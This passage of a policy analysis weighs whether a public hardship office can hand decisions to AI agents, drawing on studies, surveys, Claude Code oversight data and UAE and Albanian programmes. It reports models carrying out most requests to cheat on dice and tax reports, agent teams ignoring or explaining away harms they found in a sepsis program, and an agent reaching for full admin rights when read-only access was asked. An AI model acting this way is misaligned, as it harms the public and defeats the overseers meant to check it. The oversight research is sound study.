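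In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions in the die game asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. In a second game, participants earned money and declared it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent.

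The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. These results give some support to the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a government loses a restraint when it no longer needs officials who might refuse an order.

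The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 and 2024, so those rates don't describe current agents. The findings about rules, example data and dials are less likely to be outdated, because they are about what people asked for.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. An outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, was more effective than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. They find this discouraging because someone would have to write a separate prohibition for every task. In a public office, whoever writes them would need to be independent of the manager who might want to cheat.

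### When a team of agents leaves the problem to someone else

The hardship office uses several agents, and a group may behave differently from its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

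The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Each team had a project manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which would mean missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about 1 point. But when the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An office can therefore learn little about how a team of agents will behave from testing one agent.

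Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. The single agents' advantage, averaged across all models, fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap in the news task.

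They then tried to improve the teams. The table gives the average gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all the agents | 13 points, which could be due to chance |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 points |
| A specification and a safety lead | 32 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. On ten consulting tasks, adding an independent ethics lead also improved the proposals of the one model with a clear gap, Claude Opus 4.1.

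The results suggest that responsibility works better when one agent has both the duty and the power to act. However, the study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the standard, although someone could reasonably prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. Naming a safety lead might make the hardship office's agents more careful, but the lead is also software, so an officer would still have to supervise it and would face the difficulties that Green and Chen found.

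### When each person has their own agent

Agents that serve different people face a harder problem, because their users want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave five recent models 77 scenarios in which several users shared something scarce. They compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent.

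In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result and the team achieved 30 percent, even though its agents could message one another. Larger teams often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of the agents took any action in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to set priorities improved results at every team size.

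In another setting, agents for urgent patients tried to get them appointments at a fully booked clinic by moving routine visits. With Opus 5, teams succeeded for 70.5 percent of urgent patients and the coordinator for 84.3 percent. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3 percent after the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator did not have these instructions, so clear priorities may matter more than the number of agents.

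These comparisons favour a coordinator if the aim is the best total result. An applicant to the hardship office might still want her own agent, because a coordinator that serves everyone could decide that her claim should wait. With either arrangement, the office would need to set the order of priority itself and publish it.

The personal assistant scenarios show why a remedy has to match the fault. Agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. An agent almost always passed the request to the one placing the order, but that agent often ordered before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5 teams that had failed. Rerunning them unchanged satisfied the request 45.5 percent of the time, and letting only a lead place the order raised this to 47.4 percent. Blocking the order until the agent had read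 its messages raised it to 73.1 percent. The hardship office could use the same check to stop its agent from refusing anyone who has sent a document it has not yet read.

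## Surveys of whether the public accepts automated decisions

The public could reject the decisions of the hardship office's agents even if the office fixed the agents' faults. Surveys usually measure perceived legitimacy by describing a decision and asking people whether it is fair, acceptable or legitimate. The most informative surveys are experiments, in which researchers randomly vary a detail of the description, such as who decides, and compare the answers.

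### Software alone, or software with a person

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes an early experiment of this kind by Starke and Lünich (2020). In April 2019, they showed 572 people in Germany the same European Union budget. Some read that politicians had decided it, others that an AI system had, and others that an AI system had proposed it and politicians had approved it. The table shows the differences from politicians deciding alone, in points on a five-point scale.

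| What people rated | AI decides | AI proposes, politicians approve |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people like them could take part | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Whether it would achieve the EU's goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Whether they accepted the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference |

Everyone saw the same budget, so the lower ratings were a reaction to who had decided it. Letting politicians approve the AI's proposal removed most of the difference in ratings, although people still felt they had less say. The respondents were unpaid volunteers and better educated than the German public.

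*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a similar result from a later experiment, which asked 1,205 people in Germany about choosing sites for wind turbines. Either a citizens' council or an AI system proposed the sites, and regional officials approved them. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on people's chance to take part, with no detectable difference on the other three measures. A citizens' council involves the public more than ordinary planning does, so the gap might be smaller in practice. The survey dates from summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

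Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) asked people in the United Kingdom how much weight AI should have alongside human decision-makers. Across the three studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, experts or citizens and preferred it to give advice, but they did not want to exclude it altogether. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 survey, apparently the same work, in which more than 60 percent of respondents would approve of giving AI 25 percent of the weight and politicians 75 percent.

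It is hard to know what a weight of 25 percent would mean in the hardship office. If an officer and an agent each vote yes or no, and the officer's vote counts three times as much, the agent can never change the result. But if the officer reads the agent's recommendation before voting, its influence could be far more than 25 percent.

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) compares public support for two uses of AI in politics across two countries. In November 2024, respondents rated how far they would support each use, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

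| Use of AI | UK (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to the idea of robots making decisions. Advice from AI was also unpopular, with almost half giving it the lowest score. The word "robots" may have lowered support for the idea of automated decisions, and British and Japanese respondents may use rating scales differently. Still, the British distinguished much more sharply between advice and decisions than the Japanese did.

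General questions like these may also exaggerate opposition. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15 percent favoured using AI in political decisions, but their own respondents rated a specific plan that kept officials in charge about as highly as the alternative.

### Potholes and parole

The hardship office makes many small decisions and some that could cost a family its home. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, tested whether the importance of a decision affects how people judge it. They recruited Americans online and had 294 of them rate decisions by a computer program and 305 rate decisions by officials. Each person read 30 short scenarios and moved a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate". The slider ran from −100 to +100, but people could not see the numbers.

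Programs that chose which potholes to fix averaged 1.88, compared with −11.27 for those that decided who received health services and −13.49 for those that decided on parole. The British respondents in Haesevoets's studies considered AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

Neither distinction quite matches the one between routine and discretionary decisions. A parole decision is both important and a matter of judgement, so the American ratings can't show whether people objected to automating it because of its importance or because it requires judgement. Whether an applicant has already received the $2,000 maximum is a routine question with a clear answer, but a mistake could still leave her unable to pay the rent.

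### Adding a reviewer who changes nothing

Waldman and Martin also varied what the organisation did about its program. In some scenarios it hired a professional to oversee the decision. In others it only notified citizens that a program was making the decision, and in the rest it did neither.

| Who decided | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional overseeing it | 8.94 |
| Program, with notice to citizens | −3.86 |
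| Officials | −8.72 |
| Program, with neither | −26.39 |

Each scenario also stated an error rate between 10 and 50 percent. The researchers set this rate at random, so programs with an overseer made as many mistakes on average as programs without one. An overseer still added about 11 points to a program's rating compared with notice alone, roughly the same gain as lowering the error rate by ten percentage points. In an office that decides 300 cases a day, mentioning an overseer would therefore improve the rating about as much as preventing 30 wrong decisions each day.

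This suggests that a human reviewer can raise acceptance without improving the results. The evidence is indirect, because nobody told the respondents that the reviewer changed nothing. They may have assumed that she would correct mistakes later or hear complaints. A better experiment could tell half of the respondents that the reviewer has six minutes for each case and overturns some of the decisions, and the other half that she has 84 seconds for each case and approves all 300.

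If people reward the mere presence of a reviewer, an office could hire one officer, mention her in every letter and gain the public's acceptance without correcting the agent's errors. The public would then have less reason to demand better software or more reviewers. The temptation to do this would be greatest where errors do the most harm. An overseer added about 19 points for parole, 17 for policing and 13 for health services, but only 2 for potholes, which could be due to chance. In the experiments on reviewers, people often failed to notice when software was wrong, so the public's confidence in an overseer may be misplaced.

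People also respond to more substantial safeguards. Pickering and colleagues describe a 2023 British experiment by Horvath and colleagues in which support for AI in public services rose when the system was accurate and transparent and people could easily appeal. Applicants can find out for themselves whether an appeal exists, though they can't tell from a decision letter whether anyone read their file.

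### When the decision goes against people

People may call a decision legitimate because they like the result. In the German study of wind turbines, people's attitude to wind power predicted their acceptance of the decision much better than AI involvement did. Each additional point of support for wind power, on a five-point scale, went with 0.88 points more acceptance. Acceptance differed by 0.06 points between the AI system and the citizens' council, which could be due to chance.

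People can also accept a decision they dislike. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, everyone encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate than those who did not.

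The software in this experiment helped people understand one another, which can help someone who loses a vote see why her neighbours wanted something else. Refusing someone money is quite different, because a refused hardship applicant needs to know what the office concluded about her own case. Surveys of the general public can't show how she would react, since most respondents have never applied.

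### Trust in the officials already in charge

Distrust of officials could raise or lower support for AI. Someone who thinks officials are biased might welcome software as a replacement, or might expect the same officials to misuse it.

The survey of Britain and Japan mostly supports the second possibility. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI assist members of parliament. In Britain, support rose by about 0.1 points with each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale, and this difference halved when Pickering and colleagues accounted for people's general views on AI. Trust was clearly connected with support for letting AI decide in Japan, but not in Britain. The 20 people interviewed for *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, a Norwegian study, were generally positive about a prototype welfare service, partly because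 they trusted their government and partly because people would remain involved.

But criticism of officials can also make AI look better. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment on public-sector hiring. Researchers asked people how likely they were to face discrimination from AI systems and from human recruiters, and varied which question came first. People asked about AI first judged human recruiters more harshly.

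A related release, *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, warns that anyone who wants the public to accept AI could emphasise officials' faults instead of showing that a particular system is fair. Evidence that officials can be biased doesn't show whether the software would do better.

### More trust, but less sense of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, come closest to asking about delegating government work to AI. They surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. For each subject, people read a description of either officials doing the work or AI doing it with practical benefits. Some of the AI descriptions also mentioned a risk: that the government would come to depend on the system, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody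 could see how it reached them.

When people read only about the benefits, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. They also felt less in control. Their agreement with statements such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control" rose from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. When the description mentioned any of the risks, agreement reached about 5.4 and trust fell below its level for officials. Between 66 and 71 percent of the people who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

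Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which a government adopts AI because it works well and the public turns against it later, when it learns what the government gave up. The prediction is plausible, but the experiment could only simulate the passage of time by telling people about the risks.

The comparison also favours the officials, because nobody read about human officials whose decisions were equally hard to challenge. A description of Robodebt's appeals process might have reduced trust just as much. The safest conclusion is that people can welcome a service while feeling they are losing control of it, so a survey that measures only satisfaction will miss that feeling.

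### Imagined decisions

Most of these results come from short descriptions of imagined decisions. The decisions did not affect the respondents, and the descriptions gave them facts that real applicants seldom have, such as the program's error rate. Rating 30 scenarios in a row may also have drawn the Americans' attention to the sentence about oversight, because it was one of the few things that changed between scenarios. They received $1.70 for about ten minutes' work. Waldman and Martin acknowledge that respondents may have understood the word "legitimate" in different ways.

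Excluding people who don't answer can also affect survey results. Pickering and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped a question needed for the analysis or chose "don't know" about AI in politics, which removed about a quarter of their British sample and a fifth of their Japanese one. Those people may have been the least familiar with AI.

If opposition partly reflects unfamiliarity, it should fade as people use AI more, but the evidence is mixed. In the British and Japanese results, people who felt they knew how AI could help them were more favourable. However, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which surveyed representative samples in Switzerland twice, found that acceptance fell as AI tools became common. Using a chatbot at home differs from receiving a benefit decision from an agent, so neither finding shows how people would respond to years of good or bad service.

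### Acceptance and rightful authority

Even a perfect survey would measure only perceived legitimacy. If 80 percent of the public approved of the hardship office's agent, that would not show that the statute allows the agent to decide, that its reasons are sound or that anyone is accountable for its mistakes. The approval might come from people who will never need a hardship payment. In a survey of 142 countries that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* discusses, 47 percent of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35 percent of manufacturing and service workers. The people most likely to introduce such systems may therefore like them more than the people affected by them.

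Neither public acceptance nor public rejection proves whether an agent's decisions are justified. If people dislike an agent only because they imagine a robot, their dislike doesn't make its decisions wrongful. But if they object that nobody will listen to them, they are raising one of the philosophers' main arguments, and the office should answer it however many people agree.

The office still has good reason to ask. *Fair governance with humans and machines* points out that people's sense of being treated fairly affects whether they obey the law, and that a democratic government should respond in some way to how citizens want it to make decisions. The office could learn more by surveying its own applicants after real decisions, telling them what the reviewer did in their case, and reporting the answers of refused applicants separately. It would also need to recheck a sample of the files,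 because an applicant who doesn't know that the agent misread her payslip may report that it treated her fairly.

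## AI agents in use in companies and governments

The hardship office would learn more from the records of institutions that already use AI agents than from surveys about hypothetical agents. These records can show how often the person in charge approves an agent's action, stops it, or lets it go ahead without looking at it. The most detailed records come from programming.

### How much freedom programmers give an agent

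Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reads and changes files, runs commands and tests the results. In early 2026, users had to approve each action unless they turned on full auto-approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much autonomy people give AI agents. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Autonomy loosely means how far the agent works without human direction. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

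| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical details. Claude also stopped to ask questions, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

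However, the figures don't show that experienced users keep as much control. If a user checks each of the ten actions in a turn and has a 3 percent chance of rejecting each one, she would stop the agent at least once in 26 percent of turns. If she then switched to auto-approval and interrupted 9 percent of turns, she would step in much less often. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

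Stepping in only when needed is sensible if the user can see that something has gone wrong. A programmer can often find out by running the code. Anthropic cautions that the move to this kind of oversight may be slower, or look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. For example, a hardship officer has to read the file to know whether a refusal was unreasonable.

### Approval fatigue

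Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. According to another Anthropic report, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which gives them many opportunities to develop this fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive.

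Anthropic therefore ran a seeded-error test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that researchers were evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's figures imply these results:

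| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode did alone.

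Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs. The 89 percent figure also ignores false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Even so, the testers' own score is hard to dismiss, and it is much worse than the 60 percent detection rate assumed earlier for the hardship officer.

Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

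Many users had already weakened manual approval themselves. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any code written in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

People were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presented for approval. Some probably just preferred another approach, so this rate does not measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests they read the plans. The hardship office could have an officer approve the agent's method for a group of cases, such as how it will estimate self-employed applicants' income, before the agent starts on them.

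### When software approves software

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individuals and teams. Users can switch back to manual approval, and organisations can add their own prohibitions or turn auto mode off. This is probably a good trade for most programmers. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode detected the mismatch.

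But the change also transfers the authority to approve each action from the user to the supplier's classifier, unless she objects. If a public office accepted such a default without discussion, its final check would pass from its officers to a company's software, a clear example of authority drift. Anthropic has said it will email the administrators of large organisations before changing their default, so they will at least have a chance to decide.

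The classifier is also built to catch actions such as deleting a database or leaking a password, so it might let through a benefits office's mistaken refusal of the woman whose employer has just closed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

### Agents in other businesses

Anthropic's autonomy study also covers agents that other businesses built on its models. It examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as a database search. Almost half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

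About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was less common where supervision might matter most, at 67 percent of calls for highly complex tasks compared with 87 percent for the simplest. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. But a business may have someone check the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

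Only 0.8 percent of the actions seemed irreversible, but this is less reassuring for a whole case than for a single action, because a case can involve many actions. If the hardship agent looked up 99 facts and then sent a refusal letter, only 1 percent of its actions would be irreversible, yet that letter would determine whether the applicant could pay her rent.

*Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), from the OECD, which has no product to sell, gives a broadly similar picture. It draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and industries, including government bodies. According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none of the 25 organisations said it had given agents unrestricted autonomy. They usually limited agents to defined tasks and required a person to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments or deleting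 data.

The researchers approached 74 organisations, and those with looser controls may have been less willing to talk. Nine of the 25 were Japanese. The interviews record what organisations say their rules are, whereas the Claude Code data show how people behave under such rules. An organisation could truthfully report that a person approves every payment, even if that person approves 97 percent of them without reading them.

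### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious government programme described here. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, will oversee the plan, and a taskforce under the minister of cabinet affairs will carry it out.

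Later official statements give people a larger role. Federal officials at an August workshop heard that the guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables", according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). In September, the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) described systems that make decisions and carry out "authorised tasks", with human support when needed. None of these phrases specifies which decisions an agent may make.

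A federal decree-law announced on 8 December 2026 comes much closer. Al Amir, in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, reports that it lets federal bodies use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without amending each statute separately. The fullest account is Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026), which describes these rules:

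| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authority | Using an AI system does not transfer or delegate a public body's powers to it |
| Discretion | The system may analyse and recommend, but may not exercise discretion in the body's place |
| Human review | Review must suit the use, its risks and the system's autonomy, and can take different forms |
| Disclosure | A person must learn if AI played a substantial part in preparing a decision that legally affects them, subject to secrecy and security |
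| Appeal | Using AI must not weaken existing rights to object, appeal or ask for a review |

Under these rules, the hardship office's agent could probably refuse someone who had already received the $2,000 maximum, because the answer follows from the records. It could not decide whether a refusal was "unreasonable", though it could recommend an answer to an officer. Australia's disability scheme, by contrast, allows a program to apply outcomes that the chief executive has fixed in advance, even where the law calls for discretion.

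The public body remains legally responsible for what its system does, even if an agent issues a thousand licences that nobody looks at.

How much control people keep will depend largely on rules that the UAE cabinet has not yet issued. Those rules might require an officer to sign every refusal, or they might only require a monthly check of a small sample. By default, an agent may make a decision automatically unless another law expressly forbids it or the decision involves discretion.

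The decree-law also excludes tools that only produce content, analyse information or make suggestions and can't choose a course of action or carry it out. This leaves a gap like the one in the Australian scheme. A scoring tool would seem to fall outside the law even if officers almost always followed its ranking, so the duty to tell applicants about it might not apply.

The programme's incentives are another weakness. According to the April announcement, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the new approach. A minister who holds back an unreliable agent may therefore look worse than one who launches it on time. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so voters can't remove the rulers to whom these ministers answer. This limits how far the programme can meet Schmitz and Bryson's standard for legitimacy, which depends on officials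 who answer to elected leaders.

In November the cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and FedAI, a shared platform through which government bodies can obtain AI models and tools. According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan), the strategy's targets are to train 80,000 federal employees, at least halve the time government operations take, run at least 90 percent of the government's agentic systems on secure government infrastructure, and improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90 percent.

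The last target is hard to interpret because an office that already gets 98 percent of its decisions right can't become 90 percent more accurate. It could make 90 percent fewer errors, which would reduce the hardship office's wrong decisions from six a day to fewer than one. But a target for errors is much harder to check than a target for speed.

Fewer agents are in use than the announcements might suggest. Dubai Protocol reports that the government has launched a first group of four, including one for procurement. Mira, an assistant for people who use federal services, will not be available until March 2027. The cabinet intends it to be the only platform for those services, according to Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي*. If officials close the other routes, someone whose request Mira misinterprets may have nowhere else to apply, and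 the government will find it harder to switch Mira off.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said that it would take over awarding public contracts and free them from corruption. Diella was already the virtual assistant on the government's website for public services, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents.

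The title did not make Diella a minister in the ordinary legal sense, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, and a program is not. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he was accountable for it, much as the hardship office's director is accountable for her agents.

Diella's work on the website is also poor evidence that it could award contracts, because issuing a certificate to someone entitled to it requires little judgement. Whoever awards a road contract has to decide how to weigh a lower price against a better safety record, and whether a low bidder can finish the job.

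In December 2025 the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether the agency's own tenders had been rigged. The allegations did not concern Diella's decisions, but they are relevant to Rama's argument because the people who write a program's criteria, control its data or choose its suppliers can take bribes even if the program can't. As in the Dutch student grant agency, automation would move discretion from the officials who handle cases to those who design the system.

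In November 2026 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, spoke of procurement run entirely by AI, but also of people still making the decisions. Both could be true if people set the criteria and approve the winner while software does everything in between. Their approval would add little, however, if they could not change the ranking of bidders by Diella, the government's AI system.

### What governments could publish

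Good evidence that a government has delegated power to software would be a legal instrument granting the power and a record of decisions made under it. A speech can show only that the government wants to delegate. Many governments are not well placed to provide such a record. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) finds that member governments' internal lists of their AI uses are limited. Difficulty in measuring results has also contributed to the large number of pilot projects that have little chance of expanding.

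Officials in the OECD working group on agentic AI in government, who described their plans in September 2026, are still working out how to govern with agents in practice. They come from countries with different legal systems and don't expect agents to develop in the same way everywhere. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has already added advice on agents to its technical standard for government AI, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. The advice covers agencies that are only exploring agents as well as those using them, so it doesn't show that any agency has delegated a decision to one.

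The hardship office could publish much better evidence about its agent by reporting each month how many decisions the agent made alone, how many an officer checked, how many the officer changed, and how many applicants appealed and won. It could also report how many errors planted to test the officers were caught, because the other figures can mislead without this one.

Suppose officers check 1,000 of the month's 6,000 decisions and correct 30, so the agent appears to be right 97 percent of the time. Suppose also that the officers caught only 10 of 40 errors planted to test them. If they miss real errors at the same rate, about 120 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, and about 90 of those went to applicants even though an officer had checked their files.
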